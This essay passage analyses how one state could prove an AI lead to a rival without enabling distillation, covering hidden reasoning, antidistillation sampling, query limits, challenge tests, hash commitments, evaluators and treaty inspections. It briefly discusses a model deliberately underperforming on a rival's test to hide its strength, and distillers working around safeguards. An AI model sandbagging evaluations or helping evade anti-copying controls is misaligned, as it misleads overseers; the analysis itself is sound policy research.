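A few dozen answers are less than 1% of the smallest of these amounts that has produced a measured gain. They are negligible as training data, although one could still contain a valuable idea.

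### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide their models' full reasoning and return a summary with the answer. Hiding the reasoning seems to work well against a copier who trains directly on what the API returns. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on 10,000 of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, its score fell from 71.2% to 19.8% on MATH500 and from 28.3% to 1.6% on JEEBench. But the same replies contained enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, and Qwen reached 76.0% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench when trained with that reconstruction.

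Withholding the summaries as well gave more protection. Using only GPT-5.4 mini's answers, Zhang and colleagues got Qwen to 71.8% and 41.6%, slightly worse than with R1's freely available reasoning alone. Answers alone can still help a copier that has no comparable open model to learn from.

Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing students after reinforcement learning, a step that earlier studies had left out. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers and a version of Llama with three billion weights as the student. They could compare the summaries with the full hidden reasoning only for the Claude and GPT models, because Google had fixed the weakness that exposed Gemini's reasoning. Students trained only on summaries did worse than those trained on the full reasoning immediately after distillation, but about as well after reinforcement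 learning. The students were small and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for the large models that a state would train.

### Altering the answers

A developer can also change what its model writes so that student models learn less from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, makes the model less likely to choose words that would help a student model learn. But *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that stronger alteration makes the model's answers worse, until it may repeat meaningless words up to the length limit.

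*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage to a reasoning model with seven billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mildest setting tested cut the model's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. On harder problems, the same setting lowered accuracy only from 54.7% to 53.8%, but the strongest setting lowered it to 40.2%.

Damaging the teacher may not stop a determined copier. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of the method, which reduced a small teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the two less damaged teachers were almost as good as students of the undamaged one. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it made the teacher too inaccurate for anyone to want to use.

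Hartman and colleagues proposed removing a few influential sentences from the reasoning after the model has finished. This leaves the final answer unchanged, and student models trained on the edited reasoning did worse. But the edits make the reasoning harder for people to follow. On GSM8K, another model rated its coherence and completeness at 4.89 before any removals, 4.68 with up to five sentences removed and 1.06 with up to 30 removed.

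Other researchers rewrite the style of the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that paraphrasing the altered text made it even less useful to a student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) likewise found that an ordinary paraphrasing program did not undo its changes. These results are encouraging against simple copiers, but stronger copiers do better. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that tests with a naive copier can show that a defence fails, but not that it will succeed against other copiers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah (2026) let the student concentrate on the most useful examples, and it recovered substantially more of the teacher's skill than ordinary tests had suggested.

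### Detecting the copier

Anthropic looks for patterns that a single question would not reveal, such as thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods. It blocks requests, bans accounts and can require customers to prove their identity. But Anthropic reported that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Javaheri and colleagues consider detection across many queries more promising than altering each answer, though they believe existing systems mostly find copying after it has happened.

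State A would know who was asking, because it would have invited B, and it could count every question. But it would have difficulty telling an honest test from an attempt at copying, since both consist of hard questions on the subjects where A claims to be ahead.

A could also look for evidence of copying afterwards. In the study on rewriting, the developer hid a watermark, a recognisable pattern of text, in 10% of the reasoning it released, and could still detect it in the student's output. To use this method, A would need to query B's new model, which B could keep inside a military laboratory.

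### Spoiled answers make a poor demonstration

American agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A company can do this to a fraudulent account because it doesn't mind disappointing the user, but A wants to impress B. If A applied the mildest alteration that Hartman and colleagues tested, and B brought 100 school mathematics problems, B would see about 39 correct answers instead of 89. If B's own model could solve 60 of them, B would conclude that A was behind.

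B might also notice the alteration. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. If B discovered that A had tampered with some answers, it would have good reason to doubt the rest of the demonstration.

Refusing certain questions creates the same conflict. Anthropic reported that Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's cyberattack skills and gave up because the model's safeguards blocked too many requests. Zhipu then turned to other models with weaker safeguards. This was a success for Anthropic, which has plenty of other skills to sell. But if A wants to prove that its model does excellent AI research, it cannot have the model refuse questions on the subject.

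A would lose less by withholding the reasoning than by corrupting it. B could still check an answer if the problem had a verifiable solution, and A would not have to deceive anyone. B would have less evidence of how the model found its answers, so it would be less protected against tricks such as prepared solutions. But if B chose the problems and kept them secret until the session, A could not have prepared much.

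### Limits on a rival's access

The most useful limit is on the number of questions, because B needs far fewer answers to judge a model than to copy it. Suppose A claims that its model solves 85% of a class of problems, and B suspects the figure is only 60%. B brings 60 new problems, of which the model should solve about 51 if A's claim is true and about 36 if B is right. A model that solves 60% of such problems would have less than one chance in 10,000 of reaching 51. B could therefore tell which figure is right with 60 answers, while the student models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues trained on thousands. The limit must cover all sessions together, because B can combine what it keeps from each.

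Limiting the length of answers reduces the training data further. Sixty exchanges would contain 0.6–1.5 million tokens at Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, but only 30,000 at 500 tokens per exchange. Short answers are enough for problems with a definite solution, but not for a research proposal or a large program. To show that its model can complete long tasks, A has to allow longer answers and should allow fewer of them.

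A should hide both the reasoning and its summary, since summaries gave students most of what they needed in the tests described above. It should also prevent B from collecting answers automatically. B's experts could type their questions at a supervised terminal in a building A controls, without phones or a connection to B's network, and take away only the notes both sides had agreed on. At five minutes a question, one terminal would handle 96 questions in an eight-hour day. Collecting 5,000 answers would take 52 days, so A would notice long before B had enough.

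Such a room makes copying difficult but gives B new reasons for suspicion. B cannot see which computer is answering, so it might wonder whether A had borrowed a better model from an ally. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot's customers received answers from Claude for days while believing they were using Kimi. A would also learn from B's questions what B's researchers were working on and where they were stuck. B might withhold its most revealing questions and so find the demonstration less convincing.

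These limits cannot eliminate A's loss. In the invented case, free querying shortens A's lead by three months, but B gains one of those months merely by learning that the model exists, so strict limits could preserve at most the other two. The limits also don't stop B from getting answers that are valuable in themselves. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design, as well as for distillation. B could use five of its 60 questions to ask A's model how to fix B's training run. A could exclude B's current research problems from the session, but those are the problems on which B could best judge whether the model was better than its own researchers.

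## Choosing a demonstration that is easy to check and hard to copy from

Limits on State B's questions reduce what B can copy, but the few answers B gets still have to convince it. State A therefore needs evidence that is hard to produce, easy to check, and reveals little about how A produced it.

The prime factors of a very large number are a simple example. Finding them can take years of computing, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. They don't reveal A's method, because they are the same whichever method A used. However, they prove only that A can factor numbers. A new training method would be highly relevant to A's claim, but slow to check and easy to copy.

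### A proof that a computer can check

Solved mathematical problems come close to meeting the criterion. On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008. The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of 0s and 1s. If the string has a hidden pattern, a quantum computer can sometimes answer with exponentially fewer looks at it than an ordinary computer needs. The theorem rules out savings that large for nearly all random strings, which almost never have such patterns.

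Aaronson and Ambainis had reduced this to a question about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to a row of switches, one for each bit of the string. Each group of at most *d* switches adds some amount to the reading when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture was that at least one switch must have a sizeable effect on the reading. The effect's minimum size depends on *d* and on how much the reading varies, but not on the number of switches. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one by looking up the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly matter.

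PSI found the proof with its own research system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

Experts had been wrong about a proof of this conjecture before. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, welcomed a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein that looked clear and approachable, but it contained a mistake. When PSI announced its proof, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood it himself, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had read and understood it. B would not need to trust those experts, because its own mathematicians could read the formal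 statement to check that it was the real conjecture and relied on no extra assumptions, and then run Lean on their own computers.

B would learn some mathematics from the proof, which builds on the work of several earlier researchers, but very little about how Anthropic trained the model. One proof is also too little training data to matter.

It is hard to learn even the mathematics from some AI proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems and found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without help from AI. A proof like that would suit A, though B's own models might be able to explain it.

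### What a solved problem leaves unproved

B could not tell from the proof how much it cost to produce. A three-day run could cost a few thousand dollars or many millions, depending on how many copies of the model took part. If A can afford only one such run a year, its model matters much less than if A can afford thousands at once.

B also wouldn't learn how often the model fails. Suppose A's model has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and A tries it on 400 of them. The model has a 98% chance of solving at least one, and A can announce that success without mentioning the failures.

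Human help is also hard to see in a finished proof. AI models wrote PSI's mathematical statements, the first draft of its paper and the formal proof, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. David Turturean, who built the research system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. Aaronson did not know how much of the work was due to PSI's system and how much to Anthropic's model. The human share was larger a year earlier, when Aaronson got a useful idea from GPT-5. In his account, quoted in Willison (2025), the model first gave him a wrong answer and needed several rounds of correction, which someone shown only the idea could not have known.

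The theorem has no military or commercial use either. That makes it safe to publish, but B has to guess whether a model that excels at proofs also excels at designing weapons or running AI experiments. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check the work, whereas much of AI research requires judgement about which experiments are worth running.

A solved problem may not even prove that A is ahead. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that Anthropic's result was slightly stronger but that both settled the conjecture. A would do best to solve a problem that B's models have tried and failed to solve. A cannot know which problems those are, but B does, so B may find a particular proof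 more impressive than anyone else would.

### Scores carry less information than answers

A could show B its model's test scores or the answers themselves, which contain far more information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a thousand pass-or-fail results carry at most 1,000 bits. If B learns only how many tests the model passed, it gets at most about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible totals.

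Suppose B keeps a thousand answers, each 2,000 tokens long, from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 16.6, so the two million tokens carry at most about 33 million bits. That is about 33,000 times as much as the pass-or-fail results.

These are upper bounds, because B can predict part of what it sees. If B already expects the model to pass 85% of the tests, a thousand results carry only about 610 bits. Text is even more predictable. If B's model can predict A's answers well enough that each token adds only one bit on average, the thousand answers carry two million bits instead of 33 million.

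Bits also differ greatly in value. In the invented case, B had four equally likely methods to test, and a detail that ruled out two of them, exactly one bit of information, saved it two months. Two million bits of pure mathematics might save B no time. A should therefore keep the total small, but also check every item for the rare fact that would change B's plans.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies published a measure of capability that is only a few digits per model. Before a model learns to solve problems by reinforcement learning, it is pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, or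 a loss of 3 bits per token.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure, and published OpenAI's own figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. He suggested that laboratories set common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were also calling for agreed limits.

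Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, partly because it does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) gives the numbers.

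| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan concluded that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't cap it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall.

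Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

That trick helps a company that wants to stay under a limit. A wants to look strong, so B should worry about the opposite trick, where A reports a low loss after training on the test text or choosing text that is easy to predict. B could not rule this out by using the two companies' curves, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

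In a better test, B would bring text written that week and reveal it one piece at a time, and A's model would state its probabilities before seeing each piece. A could not fake good predictions of text it had never seen. Models divide text into tokens differently, which is one problem Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Measuring the loss per character would remove that problem. B should take away only the final figure, because a full list of probabilities would teach a student model more than the text alone. The result would still cover only what A's model learned in pretraining, and its research ability may come mostly from later stages of training.

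Loss figures reveal little information, but some of it is valuable to a competitor. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and had then begun to improve quickly again, but the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was an artefact of the measurement. A competitor deciding whether to spend on pretraining or reinforcement learning would want to know who was right. Anthropic's curve included three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model had a much lower loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed, which is encouraging for a rival short of chips.

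A month earlier the company had been more guarded. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

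### A test that the rival writes

A proof leaves B wondering about failures and human help, and B has to take a loss figure on trust. B could settle more of its doubts by setting the problems itself. A challenge test might work as follows:

1. A and B agree on the subject, the number of problems, the time limit and the rules for marking.
2. B writes the problems and an answer key, adds a long string of random characters, and gives A a hash commitment to the whole file.
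3. B hands over the problems and the clock starts.
4. Before time runs out, A gives B a hash commitment to its model's answers, also with random characters added.
5. B reveals the key and its random characters. A checks that the file matches the fingerprint it received.
6. A program marks the answers in front of both sides. They keep the results and destroy the answers.

The first commitment stops B from changing the key after it sees a good answer, and the second stops A from correcting its answers after it sees the key. The marking must run on a computer that neither side can tamper with, so A and B might use sealed hardware or have outside evaluators administer the marking.

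B should include both problems that its own models can solve and problems that they can't. If A's model solves 55 of 60 problems and B's best model solves 52, A has shown that it has a capable model but has shown hardly any lead.

The format can also test AI research, the skill A finds hardest to show safely. B could supply a small dataset, ask for a program that trains the best model it can on one chip in an hour, and test the trained model on examples B kept back. If B's researchers reached 70% accuracy on this task and A's model reaches 82%, B has good evidence of the model's research ability without having seen the code. But B has also learned that 82% is possible, so A should prefer tasks that matter little to B's own programme, even though they are less impressive.

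### How a challenge test can go wrong

A might have experts secretly helping the model, but a short time limit makes this difficult. If each problem would take a specialist a full day and A has an hour for all 60, people could not solve the problems themselves, though they could still guide the model. B can test for such help by doubling the number of problems without extending the time. A model running on enough computers should score about as well as before, while helpers would fall behind. A shortage of chips would also lower the score, so B should ask beforehand how many problems A's system can handle at once.

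Selection is harder for A when B writes the problems, but A might still repeat the test until it goes well. A model that solves 60% of such problems has about a 7% chance of solving at least 42 out of 60, and so looking like a 70% model. If A could take ten tests and report only the best, its chance of reaching 42 would be slightly better than even. The agreement should therefore require every session to be counted, including any that A abandons. A might also steer the talks towards the one subject where its model does well. B would notice this if scores fell sharply whenever B moved to a neighbouring subject.

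B's problems may also reveal what its researchers care about. A would look for an unusual number of questions on one topic, or for an obvious gap. B can make both harder to spot by writing 600 problems, committing to each separately and opening only 60. To pick the 60, each side commits to a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and the sum determines the selection, so neither side can steer the draw. B should still leave out any problem that would do serious damage if A saw it.

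The last danger is that A makes its model underperform on purpose. A may do this so that B feels less threatened, believing A's lead is six months when it is nine, or because a treaty limits models above a certain score. Clumsy underperformance looks suspicious, as when a model solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same kind, or gets only 10 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions right when guessing would give about 25. A careful developer would avoid both mistakes, so B should read any score as a minimum. A minimum is enough when A is trying to prove its strength, but it cannot show that A is staying below a limit.

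### Sealing evidence now and opening it later

Some evidence would convince B but is too useful to show today. A can commit to it now with a hash and reveal it when B has nearly caught up. A common hash function turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. B can therefore check that the revealed file is the one A committed to. A should add random characters to the file before hashing it, so that B cannot work out the contents by hashing guesses.

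A gives B the fingerprint today and the file in, say, nine months. B then computes the file's fingerprint itself, and if the two match, B knows that A had the file by the earlier date. PSI could have used this method. It told Aaronson about its proof several weeks before the announcement, and he kept the secret. If PSI had published a fingerprint of the formal proof on the day Lean accepted it, anyone could now confirm the date without relying on Aaronson or PSI.

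A sealed file proves that A had the contents, but not that a model produced them. A's researchers might have written them, or A's spies might have stolen them. A could address this by also committing to a fingerprint of the model's weights and, nine months later, letting B set new problems for the old model. By then B would have a comparable model and would gain little from the answers. B would need assurance that the old weights were the ones running, which again calls for sealed hardware.

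A could cheat by sealing a hundred different predictions and opening only the one that came true. B should insist that A provide one numbered fingerprint a month and eventually open every file. A fixed schedule also protects A, because an unscheduled fingerprint would suggest that something important had just happened.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some cryptography are another reason to be careful with hash commitments. If A's model could construct two files with the same fingerprint, A could commit to that fingerprint and later reveal whichever file suited it. If A had to commit with two unrelated hash functions, it would need a single pair of files whose fingerprints matched under both.

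Delay limits how much sealed evidence can help A in the current negotiation. If A asks for a training limit in February, B cannot yet open the file that A sealed in January. But A can open one from the previous May if B's laboratories have since matched its results.

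## Escrow and inspection by a third party

State A can't convince State B with a sealed file until it opens the file, which may be too late for the negotiation. A could instead show the contents now to a mediator, a third party that passes on only what both sides have agreed to share. The mediator could read A's records and tell B whether they support A's claim. It could also answer questions that a solved problem leaves open, such as how often the model failed and how much people helped it.

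### How a mediator removes the paradox

Suppose an inventor has a process that would save a manufacturer $10 million, and the manufacturer doubts it. The inventor gives the description to a mediator, who tests the process and tells the manufacturer only how much it would save. The manufacturer pays the agreed price to the mediator, who passes the money to the inventor and the description to the manufacturer. The manufacturer knows the value before it pays, and if it decides not to buy, it has learned almost nothing it could copy. Economists have proved that under some conditions a mediator lets the seller earn the information's full value.

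The inventor has to trust the mediator to keep the secret, and the manufacturer has to trust the mediator's valuation. In a market, either of them can sue a mediator who betrays them. A and B can't sue, but they also need less from a mediator, because A doesn't want to release anything and the mediator only has to report. However, the mediator can't hold B's concession in escrow, because B can't hand over something like a year of restraint in advance. B could therefore hear the report and still concede nothing.

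### Source-code escrow

Software companies have used mediators of this kind for decades. A developer usually sells a program in a form that computers can run and keeps the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. A bank that runs its accounts on the program would need the source code if the developer went out of business, but the developer doesn't want to hand it over while still in business. The developer therefore deposits a copy with an escrow agent, a specialised company such as Escode.

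The contract lists the events that trigger a release of the source code, typically the developer's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the software. When the customer claims that one has happened, the agent notifies the developer, which has a fixed period to object. If it objects, the agent normally keeps the code until an arbitrator or a court decides. A customer that receives the code may use it only to maintain its own copy of the program.

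The agent can also check the deposit. In the cheapest check, it confirms that the files open and match the developer's list. For a higher fee, its engineers build the program from the deposited code and test whether it works. The customer receives a report on the test without seeing the code.

A could have an escrow agent hold its training code, run it on a small scale and report the result to B, without releasing the code. In an ordinary software escrow, however, the agent never has to judge how good the program is. The customer uses it every day and already knows what it is worth, and wants the escrow as insurance against the developer's collapse. B would need the agent to judge the quality of A's system, and no agent could cheaply repeat a full training run to do so.

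### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI models come closer to what B would need, though until recently the companies could stop them from publishing. The contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work an evaluator produced using those models, as confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said that Anthropic could veto or redact their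 review, though it did neither.

Anthropic announced more generous terms in October 2026. It gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of computing and training. The evaluators see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about risk, so they act as the mediator, and the public takes the place of the buyer.

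OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The arrangements differ by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow OpenAI to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment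 Pilot with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI approves the visiting staff and that Transluce may not publish anything about models used only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

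### What a rival could learn from the reports

METR's November report on Anthropic gives an idea of how much information remains after the redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

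A rival would value that estimate because it concerns the skill hardest to demonstrate safely. But its range is wide, and Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

The report may also have revealed something useful to a rival. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A rival could take this as a reason to put more people into improving its methods instead of waiting for more chips. Redactors look for technical details and can easily miss a general remark that helps a competitor choose between research plans.

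Other things B would want to know are missing altogether. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities. B would want such a comparison between A's best model and its own. Transluce's terms rule out publishing findings on internal models, which probably include the strongest ones.

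METR also let companies leave the pilot silently before they approved the use of their information. If A had that option, it could repeat inspections until one went well, just as it could repeat a challenge test if abandoned sessions didn't count.

### Whether a rival would believe them

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

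METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic. After reading a private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

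These episodes would reassure B less than they reassure the public, which worries that an evaluator will understate how capable and dangerous a model is. B worries that the evaluator will exaggerate. An evaluator that resists pressure to call a model safe may still readily call it powerful, especially if it wants governments to take AI risk seriously. METR is also an American organisation, so if A were the United States, B would have to consider that the American government could pressure METR or give it false records.

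### Inspectors that rivals have accepted

Hostile governments have admitted inspectors to chemical plants and nuclear sites under treaties that also protect secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, assigns its inspections to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory.

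The inspected state can't refuse the inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see. The treaty's term for this is managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether relevant chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they pick at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. The OPCW's portable chemical analyser has a blinded mode for such visits, in which it compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches.

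Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and OPCW employees may see confidential material only if they need it for their work. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, far longer than A's nine-month lead. The director-general investigates suspected breaches and can waive an offender's immunity from prosecution, but the OPCW accepts no liability for what its employees leak.

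Governments have relied on these rules only to a limited extent. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The American law that implements the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has similar rules. Under its standard agreement, a country can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may examine it. The agency may share what it learns only with its governing board and staff, and only as far as they need it.

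Brazil faced a problem much like A's. It wanted to show that its plant at Resende enriched uranium only for reactor fuel, while keeping the design of its centrifuges secret. In 2004 it hid the machines behind panels, and the IAEA objected that its inspectors could not verify enough. Later that year the two sides agreed to give inspectors a better view of the surrounding pipes and equipment while keeping the centrifuges hidden. The compromise was possible because the inspectors could account for the uranium without knowing how the centrifuges worked. The evidence for a claim about AI research cannot be separated so cleanly from the secret, because the records that best prove the claim describe the research itself.

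### How inspectorates have failed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. It depended on experts lent by governments, and Iraq complained that some were spies. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that intelligence officers had worked under cover on the teams. The body that replaced UNSCOM hired its inspectors as UN employees.

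Other leaks came from staff and from the states that received the reports. In 2019 internal documents on the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack at Douma, Syria, became public. Investigators appointed by the OPCW later found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists on the day the agency sends them to member states. Iran has also accused the agency of passing information to its enemies, which the agency denies.

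A mediator is an attractive target for spies because it collects secrets that its members guard separately. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. AI evaluators have also been attacked, though less seriously. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a server METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The attackers would presumably have tried harder if METR had held State A's weights.

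Powerful members can also put pressure on an inspectorate. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A state can weaken inspections more quietly by rejecting particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced experts, as its agreement allowed.

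### Enough access to verify, little enough to be safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argued that such disputes have a common cause. Monitoring under an arms agreement must reveal enough about a state's weapons programme for others to detect cheating, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions, and states keep arming even though both sides would be better off with an agreement. They found evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Their main results also held when they extended the model to let both sides arm. That extension fits the training limit, which would bind both A and B.

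The argument can be tested on A and B with invented figures. B thinks there is an even chance that A has a nine-month lead, and will accept the limit if it becomes 80% confident of that lead. A considers the limit worth four months of lead. A true claim always passes inspection, but a false one may pass too. If the inspectors work for B, A loses the amounts given earlier for the invented case. If they work for a mediator who reports only that the claim passed, A loses the one month that B gains from knowing the model exists, and runs a 10% risk that the mediator leaks everything the inspectors saw.

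| What the inspectors see | Chance of catching a false claim | B's confidence if A passes | Months A loses to B's own inspectors | Months A expects to lose through a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 40% | 63% | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Answers to their own questions | 70% | 77% | 3 | 1.2 |
| The training method and records | 95% | 95% | 6 | 1.5 |

Only the level of access in the last row gives B enough confidence, and A would not give up six months for something worth four. Direct inspection therefore fails at every level of access, as one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument. A mediator makes the agreement possible because its inspectors can study the method while B learns only the verdict.

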